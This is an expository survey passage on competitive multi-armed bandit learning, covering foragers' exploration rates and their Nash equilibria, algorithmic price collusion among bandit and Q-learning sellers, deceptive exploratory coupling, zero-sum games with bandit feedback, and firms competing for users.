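In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner can find the value of an arm with a constant reward by trying it once, giving up at most one round's reward. On the line, a forager gives up far more to make the same discovery. Suppose the distant reward is four steps away and ε is 0.3. Once the forager has left the near site, it moves outward with probability 0.15 in each step, so only about one trip in 220 reaches the far end before the forager returns to the near site. It needs 1,045 steps on average to find the distant reward and spends about 310 of them away from the near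 one.

Other bandit models with travel separate the loss from learning from the loss from getting to an arm. In *Multi-armed Bandit Learning on a Graph* (2022), the learner knows the map but not the rewards. In *Learning from Local Walks on Dynamic Graphs with Bandit Feedback* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026), the links between arms change over time, so a learner can know which arm is best and be unable to reach it. If the network stays well enough connected, the expected loss from the final journey to the best arm does not grow with the horizon. Wolfe and Plotkin's forager incurs most of its travel losses before it knows that there is anything to find.

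### The best rate for a lone forager

A small exploration rate ε is always worse than none if the distant reward is at least two steps away, because the forager loses nearby reward in proportion to ε, while its chance of walking d steps outward shrinks like ε^d. A much higher rate may still be better than zero.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that the best rate is zero until R passes a threshold R*, and then jumps to a positive value. The table gives approximate thresholds for a horizon of 5,000 steps, calculated from their formulas.

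| Steps to the distant reward | Threshold R* | Best rate at the threshold | Average steps to find the reward | Share of later steps spent there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 2,500 | 76% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.71 | 2,300 | 29% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.89 | 3,200 | 11% |

The last column shows why the thresholds rise so steeply. A forager that explores enough to find a distant reward keeps exploring at the same rate afterwards, so it keeps wandering away from the reward. When the reward is ten steps away, the forager is there only 29% of the time, so R has to be 3.4 just to match the near reward, before counting the time spent searching.

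For a fixed R, the best exploration rate rises with the distance to the reward, because a longer walk needs more exploration, until a critical distance where it drops to zero. With R at 10, for example, a lone forager should explore if the reward is 10 steps away but not if it is 20 steps away. If the distance varies randomly, the best rate is close to the one for the average distance, except near the point where exploring stops being worthwhile.

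### How a rival changes the best rate

Suppose Alice and Bob are four steps from a reward of 2.1. If they knew both rewards and travel took no time, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, they would share the larger one. On the line, Bob's best exploration rate depends on Alice's.

If Alice never explores, Bob gets only half of the near reward by staying, or 2,500 in total, and has no competition for the distant one. He faces the same choice as a lone forager with R doubled to 4.2. His best exploration rate is about 0.3, which earns him about 6,390.

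If Alice explores at a moderate rate, she finds the distant reward and spends most of her time there. Bob would have to share that reward if he went there too, but he has the near reward to himself while she is away. As Alice's exploration rate rises from 0.27 to 0.31, Bob's best rate drops from a positive value to zero.

If Alice explores very often, she finds the reward but rarely stays there. At an exploration rate of 0.9, she is there in only about 18% of her later steps, so Bob would rarely have to share the reward and should explore again.

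This example has three Nash equilibria. Both foragers explore in one of them, and in each of the remaining two, one forager explores while its rival stays.

| Outcome | Exploration rates | Pair's total reward | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explores | 0.30 and 0 | 11,082 | Yes |
| Both explore | 0.28 and 0.28 | 9,357 | Yes |
| Both stay | 0 and 0 | 5,000 | No |

When both agents explore, the near reward often goes uncollected, and they split the distant one whenever they meet there. The pair earns only 84% of what it would earn if one of them stayed.

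In this example, even the forager that stopped exploring would end up slightly better off. Each earns about 4,680 when both explore. If Bob stopped and Alice kept her rate at 0.28, he would earn about 4,610. If she then raised it to 0.30, her best rate against a rival that doesn't explore, he would earn about 4,690. Because Bob would earn less if he stopped and Alice didn't adjust, the worse outcome, in which both explore, is stable.

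It is also the outcome that foragers are most likely to reach. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated pairs in which each forager, after every game, compares its rate with slightly higher and lower ones and adopts whichever would have earned the most. From 83% of starting points, both foragers ended up exploring. Some pairs that started with low rates both stopped exploring, although that is not a Nash equilibrium. A forager at zero could gain only by raising its rate a lot, so small adjustments leave it there.

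### When both stay

Both foragers staying is a Nash equilibrium exactly when R is at most half the lone forager's threshold. To see why, let D be the expected number of steps a forager spends at the distant reward if it explores at a given rate, and let A be the number it spends away from the near one, with later steps discounted in both cases. A lone forager gains

R × D − A

by exploring instead of staying. Exploring pays if R is greater than A/D for some rate, so the threshold R* is the smallest value of A/D over all rates.

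Against a rival that stays, a forager gives up only half of the near reward by leaving. It gains

R × D − A/2,

which is positive when 2R is greater than A/D. Exploring therefore pays at some rate once 2R exceeds R*.

If R is below R*/2, the only equilibrium is for both foragers to stay. When a rival explores, a forager that stays gets the near reward to itself, while one that explores may have to share the reward at the distant site. A rival's exploration can therefore only make exploring less attractive, so if exploring is not worthwhile against a rival that stays, it is not worthwhile against any rival.

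Competition can make a forager explore when it would not do so alone. At a distance of ten steps, a lone forager leaves the near site only if R is above 4.6. With two foragers, crowding at the near site makes one of them leave if R is above about 2.3.

Below that point, it is wasteful for both foragers to stay at the near site, because together they collect no more there than one would alone. With R at 2.2 and ten steps to walk, each earns 2,500 if both stay. If one explored at a rate of 0.71, it would earn about 2,420 and the other about 4,770. Their combined earnings would rise by 44%, but the explorer would earn slightly less than if it had stayed.

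### How often the stable outcome is a poor one

As R rises at a given distance, the equilibrium changes from both foragers staying, to one exploring, to both exploring. Wolfe and Plotkin checked distances of 1 to 30 steps, values of R from 2.1 to 20, and horizons of 1,000, 5,000 and 100,000 steps. The table covers outcomes that are stable against small changes in either forager's rate. "Best" means that no other such outcome gives the pair a higher total in the same setting.

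| Outcome | Nash equilibrium and best | Nash equilibrium, not best | Best, not a Nash equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both explore | 53.7% | 5.7% | 0% | 40.6% |
| One explores | 20.2% | 0% | 29.9% | 49.9% |

Whenever it is an equilibrium for one forager to explore and the other to stay, it is also best for the pair. When it is an equilibrium for both to explore, it is not best for the pair in about one in ten cases. In those cases, R is high enough for a second explorer to gain, but the gain is smaller than the near reward the pair gives up.

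Including cases where both foragers stay, an equilibrium is worse for the pair than some other stable outcome in 48% of settings at a horizon of 1,000 steps, 27% at 5,000 and 15% at 100,000. But both foragers would individually gain from the better outcome in fewer than 1% of settings, including the example with R at 2.1. Usually one forager would lose, so the two have a conflict of interest and not just a coordination problem.

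### A signal that the reward has been found

Wolfe and Plotkin then consider a case where a forager that reaches the distant reward alerts the other, which can switch to a different exploration rate. The alert could be a call or a scent, or the other forager might notice the discovery. The other forager does not learn from the alert how large the reward is.

When R is 2.1 and the walk is four steps, the only equilibrium is now for both foragers to explore at a rate of 0.36 until one finds the reward, and for the other then to stop. The pair's total rises from 9,357 to 11,362, more than any pair of fixed rates can earn. Together they find the reward in about 260 steps on average, compared with 1,045 for one forager exploring at a rate of 0.3. Which forager gets the distant reward is random, so neither has to agree in advance to stay.

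The signal is less effective in most other settings. Among settings where both foragers explore in the worst equilibrium and the pair could do better, it removes the problem in 31% at a horizon of 1,000 steps, 25% at 5,000 and 8% at 100,000. It cannot help when both stay, because neither forager reaches the reward, so neither sends the signal.

### If the rate could change

A forager in this model can respond to its rival's discovery but not to its own. If it instead moved at random until it found the distant reward and then stopped exploring, it would find a reward ten steps away after 100 steps on average. A lone forager would then gain from exploring whenever R was above about 1.02, compared with 4.6 for a fixed rate. Most of the loss that seems to come from distance therefore comes from continuing to explore after finding the reward.

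Competition would still lead to a poor outcome. With R at 2.2, two foragers that stopped exploring after their discovery would both travel to the distant reward and share it, earning 2.2 per step between them. They would earn 3.2 if one went and the other stayed. Too many would go, and the region where both stay would largely disappear.

The ε-greedy rule also slows the search itself, because a forager that takes one step outward usually turns back. A forager that committed to a four-step trip would find the reward on its first attempt. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows the same problem in learning algorithms, with an example in which the expected learning time of step-by-step random exploration doubles with each additional step of distance. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) kept the fixed rate but had the learner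 repeat each exploratory move for a random length of time. This improved exploration across many tasks, and durations modelled on animal foraging worked particularly well. Wolfe and Plotkin acknowledge that a rule with such commitment might do better, but they wanted the simplest rule that has to balance exploring and exploiting.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) also treats the exploration rate of a learning algorithm as a strategy. Two players each choose an exploration rate, a learning rate and a discount factor, and each player's payoff is the average profit of the resulting algorithm. The paper excludes exploration rates above 0.5 as unrealistic. On the line, the same cap would raise a lone forager's threshold at ten steps from 4.6 to about 26, so the results for long distances depend on foragers that move at random most of the time.

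### More than two foragers

Whether a larger group would divide the work depends on the payoffs. In *The illusion of conformity*, Dubois (2026) simulated groups of 5 to 20 animals that adjusted their exploration in small steps, much like Wolfe and Plotkin's pairs. About 95% of groups converged on a single level of exploration. These animals had no separate reward for staying, though. More exploration brought a larger share of the same food, and predators tended to pick out animals that behaved differently from the group. When Dubois allowed each animal to move only 0.3 from its initial level, differences persisted in 84% of groups.

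In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), learners choose between routes that slow down as more learners use them. Individual learners profit from having settings that differ from everyone else's, as Bob does when Alice stays.

McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, studied a choice closer to that of Alice and Bob. Each member of a group either stays home and earns 1 or goes to a common site and shares V with everyone else there. With ten foragers and V at 5.5, five go and earn 1.1 each, and five stay. A sixth visitor would reduce the share to 0.92, less than the payoff for staying home. Everyone would prefer to be among those who go because they earn more, but their advantage shrinks as groups get larger.

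If the others learn from experience, a forager can push them into the worse role. McNamara and colleagues gave one forager an exaggerated sense of how rewarding the common site was. That forager kept visiting the site even when it was crowded, the others learned to stay home, and the biased forager earned more than they did. In evolutionary simulations, this bias spread.

Alice could also gain by committing first in Wolfe and Plotkin's game. If she could commit to an exploration rate of 0.31 and Bob then chose his best response, he would stay and she would earn about 6,390 instead of 4,680. Their foragers don't use this advantage because they adjust at the same time and neither anticipates the other's response.

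It is still an open question how inherited exploration rates would evolve in a population playing this game. In *Skill learning and the evolution of social learning mechanisms*, van der Post, Franz and Laland (2016) simulated a related case with 100 foragers in groups of up to 20, each with an exploration rate that it inherited and kept for life. Learning from others did not always lead to free-riding, because watching a neighbour often prompted a forager to try a food itself, which produced new information.

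### Shorter horizons

The results assume that a forager that has found the distant reward always heads back to it, even from the near site and even if it has to share. This requires β^d × R/2 to be greater than 1. In the example, with R at 2.1 and a distance of four steps, any horizon longer than about 82 steps is enough, so the assumption is not very restrictive.

The horizon matters more for how often the outcome is poor. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if a patch has a fixed probability of running out at each step, and both foragers then start again in a similar patch with no memory of the last, the game is the same as one with a shorter horizon. If that probability is one in 1,000, a horizon of 5,000 steps shrinks to about 830. The equilibrium is more often poor at short horizons, so it should also be poor more often when patches run out quickly. The proof does not cover rewards that change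 while the foragers keep their positions and memories.

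## Learners that treat their rivals as part of the environment

In the earlier example of two shops, the payoff of a price depends on what the rival charges, whereas a site in Wolfe and Plotkin's game has a fixed payoff. A high price earns 3 if the rival also prices high and 1 if it prices low, while a low price earns 4 or 2 in the same two cases. If the rival prices high in a share x of rounds, a high price earns 1 + 2x on average and a low price earns 2 + 2x. Both averages change as the rival learns, but the low price's average is always 1 higher.

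A shop can still run an ordinary bandit algorithm, with one arm for each price, and treat its rival's behaviour as part of the environment. Guarantees that assume fixed mean rewards, such as UCB's logarithmic regret, then no longer apply. The shop compares its average profit at the high price with its average profit at the low price, and this comparison is fair only if the rival behaved the same way in both sets of rounds.

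### Identical learners move in step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, worked out what happens when profits contain no noise and both shops run UCB, using the current round instead of the horizon to calculate each price's bonus.

Each shop tries each price once in the first two rounds. If both use the same order, each earns 3 from the high price and 2 from the low one. Because their records are identical and their rule has no randomness, they choose the same price in round 3 and in every later round, so neither sees what happens when their prices differ. UCB makes them retest the low price occasionally, but always in the same rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, they choose the low price only about 17 times.

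If the shops start in opposite orders, each earns 1 from the high price and 4 from the low one. Their records are still identical, so they again choose the same price in every round from round 3. Each shop then earns 3 in a high-price round and 2 in a low-price round. After five rounds at each price, the high price averages 2.6 and the low price 2.4, and the shops settle on the high price.

When both shops price high, each earns 3 but would have earned 4 by pricing low against the rival's actual price, so its regret against always pricing low grows by about 1 per round. Each shop still earns more than the 2 it would earn in equilibrium. If one shop switched to the low price for good, the other would earn less from pricing high and would eventually price low too.

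### Why independent exploration breaks the pattern

Let h be the share of a shop's high-price rounds in which its rival also priced high, and let l be the share of its low-price rounds in which its rival also priced low. The high price then averages 1 + 2h and the low price 4 − 2l, so the high price looks better only if

h + l > 1.5.

When the shops always make the same choice, h and l are both 1. When they choose independently, h is x and l is 1 − x, so h and l add up to 1. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan prove more generally in *The Illusion of Collusion* that in any prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative action can have the higher average only if the learners' choices are positively correlated.

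The ε-greedy rule removes the correlation. Suppose ε is 0.1 and both shops favour the high price. Each shop then faces a high price from its rival 95% of the time, whatever it charges itself, so in the long run the high price averages 2.9 and the low price 3.9. Both shops switch to the low price. The averages then move towards 1.1 for the high price and 2.1 for the low price, so neither shop has a reason to switch back.

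| Rule that both learners use | Do they settle on cooperation? |
|---|---|
| ε-greedy, fixed exploration rate | Never |
| Explore-then-commit, random trials | Sometimes, but less often with more trials |
| Explore-then-commit, same fixed order of trials | Always |
| ε-greedy, falling exploration rate | Depends mainly on the payoffs |
| UCB, identical settings | Always |
| UCB, different settings | In 41% of simulated games |
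| UCB, one learner starts up to 99 rounds earlier | In 38% of simulated games |

With random trials, the shops can cooperate only if their choices happen to match. For these payoffs, Douglas and colleagues' approximation implies that the chance of this falls roughly like e^(−m/8), where m is the number of exploratory rounds.

A falling exploration rate can turn early competition into later cooperation. While the shops explore often, the low price looks better, so they choose it more and more and its average falls to 2. By then they charge the high price mainly in random trials. If the exploration rate falls slowly, the rival also charges the high price in about a quarter of these trials, which gives the high price an average of 1.5. The shops usually stay with the low price because 1.5 is below 2. If they earned less than 1.5 each when both charged the low price, they would usually end up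 charging the high price.

Learners can sometimes cooperate even if their randomness never fades. If both shops price high with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds, h + l is about 1.31. That is too low for these shops to cooperate, but high enough in games where undercutting gains little and a price war hurts a lot.

The results for unequal UCB learners come from more than 70,000 simulated games per case, with randomly chosen payoffs. Small changes in the payoffs or settings could switch the outcome, and Douglas and colleagues found no simple pattern that predicts it.

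### Noise in pricing experiments

Hansen and colleagues also simulated two sellers choosing among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. Each seller's demand was 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r, where p is its own price and r its rival's. The equilibrium price is 0.40, and the price that maximises joint profit is 0.80. Both sellers ran a version of UCB for two million rounds, and each saw only its own profit plus random noise. The table gives median prices over the last 1,000 rounds of 500 simulations.

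| Largest noise in one profit reading | Price with UCB | Simulations in which UCB prices were within 0.01 of each other | Price with ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 0.47 | 3% | 0.42 |
| ±2.5 | 0.48 | 7% | 0.41 |
| ±1 | 0.64 | 25% | 0.41 |
| ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% | 0.41 |

Heavy noise gives the sellers different records, so they explore independently and end up near the equilibrium price. With little noise, their experiments coincide. A seller that raises its price by 0.1 loses 0.09 of demand if its rival's price stays the same, but only 0.03 if its rival raises its price by the same amount. A seller whose tests always coincide with its rival's therefore concludes that high prices drive away few buyers. At the lowest noise level, each seller earned only 81% of what it could have earned by choosing the best price against its rival's.

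Even the smallest noise in the table is more than half the equilibrium profit of 0.144 per round, so high prices do not require a nearly noise-free market. However, the proof covers only two prices and no noise, and Hansen and colleagues leave open how much noise would restore competition.

They also looked for the pattern in the prices charged by the top two Amazon sellers of 830 products. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1. Products with the steadiest demand, judged by how evenly new reviews arrived, tended to have more closely correlated prices, and their top sellers charged more relative to other sellers. But pairs in which neither seller appeared to use competitive pricing software had a higher median correlation (0.54) than pairs in which both did (0.14). The data therefore fit the theory but don't show that bandit algorithms caused the pattern.

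### Different algorithms and different timing

Later work examined whether high prices persist when sellers are less alike. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) considers "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose a price if another would clearly have earned more on average over all rounds so far. That average includes rounds in which the seller charged a different price, whereas UCB averages a price's profit only over the rounds in which it charged that price.

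This difference determines which price the two shops end up charging. In every round, the low price would have earned 1 more whatever the rival did, so a mean-based learner must end up pricing low. Exp3, an algorithm designed for rewards that can change in any way, estimates these averages by choosing prices at random and dividing each profit by the probability of the chosen price, so profits from rarely chosen prices count for more. UCB does not choose at random, so it cannot make this correction.

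Bichler and colleagues prove that when all sellers use mean-based algorithms, prices end up at or next to the equilibrium in two standard pricing models. In one, the cheapest seller serves the whole market. In the other, demand is linear, as in the simulations by Hansen and colleagues. The mean-based version of Exp3 learns slowly, so Bichler and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a faster version that the proof does not cover.

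In these experiments, two sellers chose among 21 prices for 250,000 rounds. Two UCB sellers kept prices high, but this effect was much weaker with more than three UCB sellers. ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and Exp3 all led to prices near equilibrium. Pairs of sellers with different algorithms seldom kept prices high, even when one used UCB. High prices are therefore less likely in a market where sellers buy different software, but the simulations in *The Illusion of Collusion* suggest that different settings of the same software are not enough to prevent them.

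*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) studies sellers that use a form of Q-learning that keeps a running value for each price and gives recent profits more weight. These sellers can cooperate in cycles even when their exploration rate stays fixed. The proof that ε-greedy learners always compete does not apply to them, because it assumes that a learner weights all past rewards equally.

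In the two-price version, both sellers start at the high price. One happens to try the low price, finds that it earns more, and keeps using it. The other soon does the same. Both now earn little from the low price, so their estimates of its value fall below those for the high price. This happens at about the same time for both sellers, so they return to the high price together and the cycle starts again.

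The cycle depends on both sellers changing prices at the same time. If only one returns to the high price, it earns 1 instead of 2 and goes back to the low price. Conjeaud and colleagues varied the probability that both sellers update together. When that probability was zero, profits were close to the competitive level. When they switched a pair of learners from simultaneous to separate updates partway through a run, cooperation collapsed.

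Learners that could see their rival's current price kept prices high even when they updated at different times, and they temporarily cut their own prices after a rival did. Learners that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update mostly lost this ability. Western Australian law requires petrol stations to update their prices simultaneously once a day, which Conjeaud and colleagues regard as a risk if algorithms set the prices.

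### Is this collusion?

Whether learning algorithms that reach high prices are colluding depends on the definition, and Bichler and colleagues contrast two. For the economist Joseph Harrington, firms collude when their strategies reward a rival for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. Ibrahim Abada and co-authors argue that high prices harm consumers however they arise, and Bichler and colleagues adopt this outcome-based view. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) also defines algorithmic collusion by the prices that independent algorithms reach.

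Two UCB shops fit only the outcome-based definition of collusion, because neither algorithm models its rival or can make a threat. Conjeaud and colleagues call such outcomes "spurious" collusion and consider them unlikely in retail markets, where sellers change prices at different times. In their view, regulators should worry more about algorithms that can observe a rival's current price. Douglas and colleagues point out that banning algorithms from using rivals' prices would not prevent high prices between identical learners, because these learners never use rivals' prices. American courts often look for evidence of an agreement, which these models do not provide.

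*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* cites evidence that when algorithms have learned together to set high prices, competitive pricing returns if they meet new opponents or if their exploration favours low prices. But firms may not want the random exploration that keeps prices low. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) models two firms that choose the exploration rates of their Q-learning algorithms, including zero, and proves that every Nash equilibrium in these rates leads to collusion.

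Field evidence is limited because outsiders rarely know which algorithms firms use. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in local German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits a mechanism that needs two learners, but it does not show whether the higher margins came from accidental correlation or learned punishment.

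### Linking exploration on purpose

The learners discussed so far explore together by accident. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) study a learner that deliberately links its exploration to its rival's, which they call exploratory coupling. Earlier work had shown that learners in a broad class of games reach the Nash equilibrium if they explore independently and in private. Tang and colleagues show that when one learner has a leaked signal of the other's exploration, both still converge at the same rate, but to a different outcome, called a deceptive Nash equilibrium.

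In their model, actions are continuous. When the two sellers with linear demand use the algorithm, each tosses a coin every round and charges slightly more or slightly less than its current price. It then shifts its current price in the direction that seems to raise profit. If the tosses are independent, the effects of the rival's price changes average out, and both sellers' prices approach 0.40.

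Now suppose Bob finds out Alice's toss before he sets his price, and adds a step of the same size and direction to his own test. When Alice tests a higher price, Bob's is higher too, so she keeps some buyers who would otherwise have left. She credits this to her own price and raises it. In general, her estimate of how her profit changes with her own price is off by

c × (how strongly the signal tracks her test) × (how her profit changes with Bob's price),

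where c is the strength with which Bob copies the signal. Making the tests smaller does not remove this error.

| Exploration | Alice's price | Bob's price | Alice's profit | Bob's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Bob copies Alice's tests half the time | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.145 | 0.167 |
| Bob always copies Alice's tests | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.123 | 0.207 |
| Both use the same coin toss | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

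The last row applies Tang and colleagues' formula to both sellers, although their model covers only the case where one learner deceives the other. The result is the monopoly price, which Hansen and colleagues' UCB sellers approached when noise was low.

The theorem covers only games in which a condition called strong monotonicity guarantees a single equilibrium, and Bob's copying must be weak enough to preserve this condition. In the pricing example, the guarantee holds for c below 2 if Bob sees every toss. Deception has no effect if the signal is uncorrelated with Alice's tests, or if a small change in Bob's action would not affect her profit at the equilibrium.

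Alice can protect herself without knowing that Bob is cheating. Tang and colleagues simulated two players who divide demand between two resources. In these simulations, learning returned to the ordinary equilibrium if the leaked signal arrived a round late, if the victim redrew its test after the leak, or if the victim privately reversed the test's direction half the time.

### Learners that know they are in a game

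A learner that knows it has a rival and can see the rival's choices can record rewards for pairs of actions instead of just its own actions. The shops would then have four pairs to learn about, each with a fixed average profit, which would remove the problem of shifting means.

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies explore-then-commit to pairs of actions in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. A central controller makes the players try every pair k times, estimates the payoff table, and then has them play the table's equilibrium in all remaining rounds. The paper assumes that the game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

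In the following game, the row player wants a high number and the column player a low one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Row 2** | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The equilibrium is row 1 and column 1. A row player that tracked only the average reward of each row would find the rows equally good against a rival that chose columns by coin toss, and would prefer row 2 if the rival chose column 2 more often. The table of pairs avoids this error, but the players have to explore four pairs instead of two rows. With ten actions each, they would have to explore 100 pairs.

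The gap Δ of a pair is the amount the row player could gain by changing its action plus the amount the column player could gain by changing its own. For row 2 and column 1, Δ is 0.1, because only the row player would gain. If σ measures the noise in the payoffs, the chance of mistaking a pair for the equilibrium after k trials of each is at most e^(−kΔ²/16σ²).

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis work out the best k for a simplified game with only two pairs, in which just one player has a choice:

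k = (16σ²/Δ²) × ln(Δ²T/16σ²).

The resulting regret is at most

Δ + (16σ²/Δ) × (1 + ln(Δ²T/16σ²)).

If the formula for k gives less than 1, they use one trial per pair and the second logarithm counts as zero. Regret cannot exceed TΔ. The table uses σ = 0.5, which is large enough for any rewards between 0 and 1.

| Gap | Trials per pair, 10,000 rounds | Regret at most | Trials per pair, 1,000,000 rounds | Regret at most |
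|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 461 | 112 | 922 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 1,288 | 169 | 3,130 | 353 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 200 | 46,052 | 1,121 |

When the gap is 0.1 or 0.2, the upper limit on regret roughly doubles if there are a hundred times as many rounds. When the gap is 0.02, exploring is not worthwhile over 10,000 rounds, and the limit is 0.02 per round. The highest limit for any gap over T rounds is about 2.4√T. Actual regret can be much lower than these limits.

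Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis propose a second algorithm for players who do not know the gap. It explores in stages and drops pairs that are clearly not close to an equilibrium. Its regret grows at most like log(TΔ²)/Δ. In simulations with two actions per player and 10,000 rounds, it had lower regret than fixed exploration followed by commitment.

The central controller is a strong assumption for rivals, since neither has an obvious reason to help the other explore. In other work from 2025, each player independently runs Tsallis-INF, the algorithm that Zhan and colleagues tested for best-arm identification, and regret still grows only like log T when the game has an equilibrium without randomisation. However, in Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis' simulations, Tsallis-INF failed to find the equilibrium when the gap was small.

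## Firms that learn only from the users they win

Two shops or two foragers get in each other's way, but each still plays in every round. A search engine might not, because it can test a new way of ranking results only on the people who use it. Yishay Mansour, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Steven Wu modelled this kind of competition in 2017, and Aridor and colleagues later added simulations to the theorems.

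In their duopoly, or two-firm market, each firm commits to an algorithm in advance and wants as many users as possible. In the theorems, users see no record of either firm's performance, but they know the algorithms, the prior and their own place in the queue, so they can calculate an expected reward at each firm. The results depend on how strongly users react to a difference between the two expected rewards.

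### When every user picks the better firm

Suppose there are two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.6. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its expected reward is 0.5. A greedy firm always plays the known arm. An exploring firm tries the unknown arm on its first user, then stays with it after a success and switches to the known arm after a failure.

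The exploring firm's first user has an expected reward of 0.5. Every later user has an expected reward of 0.633, because half the time the trial succeeds and the arm's expected reward rises to 2/3, and half the time it fails and the firm returns to the arm that gives 0.6. If the exploring firm had all the users, it would make up the 0.1 lost on the first user by its fourth.

But the exploring firm never gets a first user. User 1 picks the greedy firm because it offers 0.6 and the exploring firm offers 0.5. User 2 can work out that user 1 chose the greedy firm, so the exploring firm has still learned nothing and still offers 0.5. All later users reason the same way.

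Aridor and colleagues prove that if one firm is greedy and its rival's algorithm first departs from greedy play at its nth user, then every user from the nth onwards picks the greedy firm. Greedy play is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to be greedy.

The first compares the algorithms at the step where they part. Until then they have made the same choices, so their records are equally likely to contain any given results. At that step, greedy play takes the arm with the highest expected mean and the other algorithm sometimes takes a different one, so the other algorithm's expected reward is strictly lower. (The prior must not let two arms look exactly equally good.)

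The second lemma is a "sudden death" property. Once a user strictly prefers one firm, all later users prefer it too. That firm keeps getting data, and under greedy play more data never lowers the expected reward. The rival gets no users, so the expected reward it offers does not change.

Joining the lemmas takes one more step, because users do not know how many customers each firm has had. Until the algorithms differ, users are indifferent and toss a coin. If the rival first explores at its nth user, this can affect user n only if the rival has served all n − 1 earlier users, which has probability 1/2^(n−1). For example, if the rival first explores at its 11th user and the trial lowers that user's expected reward by 0.1, user 11 expects the rival to be worse by only about 0.0001. That difference is enough to move the whole market to the greedy firm. Real users would not notice it, so the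 theorem describes a limiting case of very sharp competition.

How users break ties affects the outcome just as much. If indifferent users always choose firm 1, it can win every user by always playing the arm with the highest prior mean, whatever the results. If they are only more likely to choose firm 1, it can still win everyone after the first few users by playing greedily, provided some possible results would make greedy play switch arms.

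Users lose from this competition. In the example, a firm that knew the unknown arm's probability could give its users an average reward of 0.68. Two greedy firms give them 0.6, a total loss of 160 over 2,000 users.

### A few users who choose at random

Suppose one user in ten picks a firm by coin toss, perhaps because they have never compared the two. Each firm then gets at least 5% of users whatever it does, and the exploring firm can run its trial on one of them.

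After t − 1 users, the probability that the exploring firm has not yet had any is 0.95^(t−1). User t therefore expects it to offer

0.5 × 0.95^(t−1) + 0.633 × (1 − 0.95^(t−1)),

which rises above 0.6 once 0.95^(t−1) is below one quarter. That happens at user 29. From then on, everyone who compares the firms picks the exploring one, and it gets 95% of users.

In the general theorem, an algorithm's shortfall at step n is the expected gap between the best arm's mean and the reward of the algorithm's nth user, averaged over the prior. When 10% of users choose a firm at random, an algorithm is sure to win all the other users eventually if its shortfall is less than half its rival's even when it has had only one fortieth as many users.

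This condition is hard to meet. Thompson sampling's shortfall shrinks roughly like 1/√n, while the shortfall of algorithms that explore on a fixed schedule can shrink about like 1/n^(1/3). Ignoring constants, Thompson sampling needs about four million users to meet the condition against such an algorithm, and about 25,000 against a greedy firm whose shortfall stays at 0.08, as in the example. Users may switch much earlier, as they did at user 29, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

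The rule that better algorithms win has an exception. A firm can beat any algorithm other than greedy play by copying it and mixing in some greedy choices. For example, a copycat could toss a coin for each user. On heads it makes the greedy choice and discards the result, and on tails it does what the exploring firm would do. Its first user expects a reward of 0.55 instead of 0.5, so users who compare the firms prefer it from the start. If 10% of users choose a firm at random, the copycat gets 95% of all users. It discards half of its data but still learns from 47.5% of users, while the original learns from 5%. The copycat would still win if it made greedy choices for up to 94% of its users.

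A copycat can be beaten by a slightly greedier copycat, and so on down to greedy play itself, which loses to an algorithm like Thompson sampling if the horizon is long enough. So when firms may choose any such mixture, and greedy play has a lasting shortfall, the game has no equilibrium in which each firm picks a single algorithm. If they can choose only among a few distinct types of algorithm and one is much better than the rest, that one is weakly dominant over a long horizon. Aridor and colleagues consider this case more realistic because firms are more likely to choose between broad types than to fine-tune a mixture against a rival.

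### When choice varies smoothly

Even when some users choose at random, there is still a sharp threshold, because all the others choose the firm with the higher expected reward, however small the difference. In a third version, the probability of choosing a firm changes gradually with the difference in expected reward, so a slightly worse firm gets slightly less than half of the users.

A better algorithm then needs only a small edge. It is enough that its shortfall tends to zero and is, say, 1% smaller than its rival's even with 1% fewer users. It may start behind, but it keeps getting some users, so its shortfall shrinks, its offer approaches its rival's, and its share approaches one half. Once the two firms have nearly equal amounts of data, the one that uses data better moves ahead.

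The lead may be tiny. The theorem guarantees the better firm a share of at least

1/2 + (c × a × rival's shortfall) / 4,

where c is the minimum rate at which users respond to small differences and a is the proportion by which the better algorithm's shortfall is lower. If c is 1, a is 0.4 and the rival's shortfall is 0.08, that is 50.8%. If the rival is also learning, the lead shrinks towards zero. It still adds up to a growing number of users as long as the rival's total regret keeps growing.

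### What the simulations found

In the simulations, users chose a firm by its score, the average reward of its last 100 users. Aridor and colleagues used ten arms, 2,000 users and 1,000 random draws of the arms' means. Before competing, each firm served a fixed number of users alone, a warm start that gave it an initial score.

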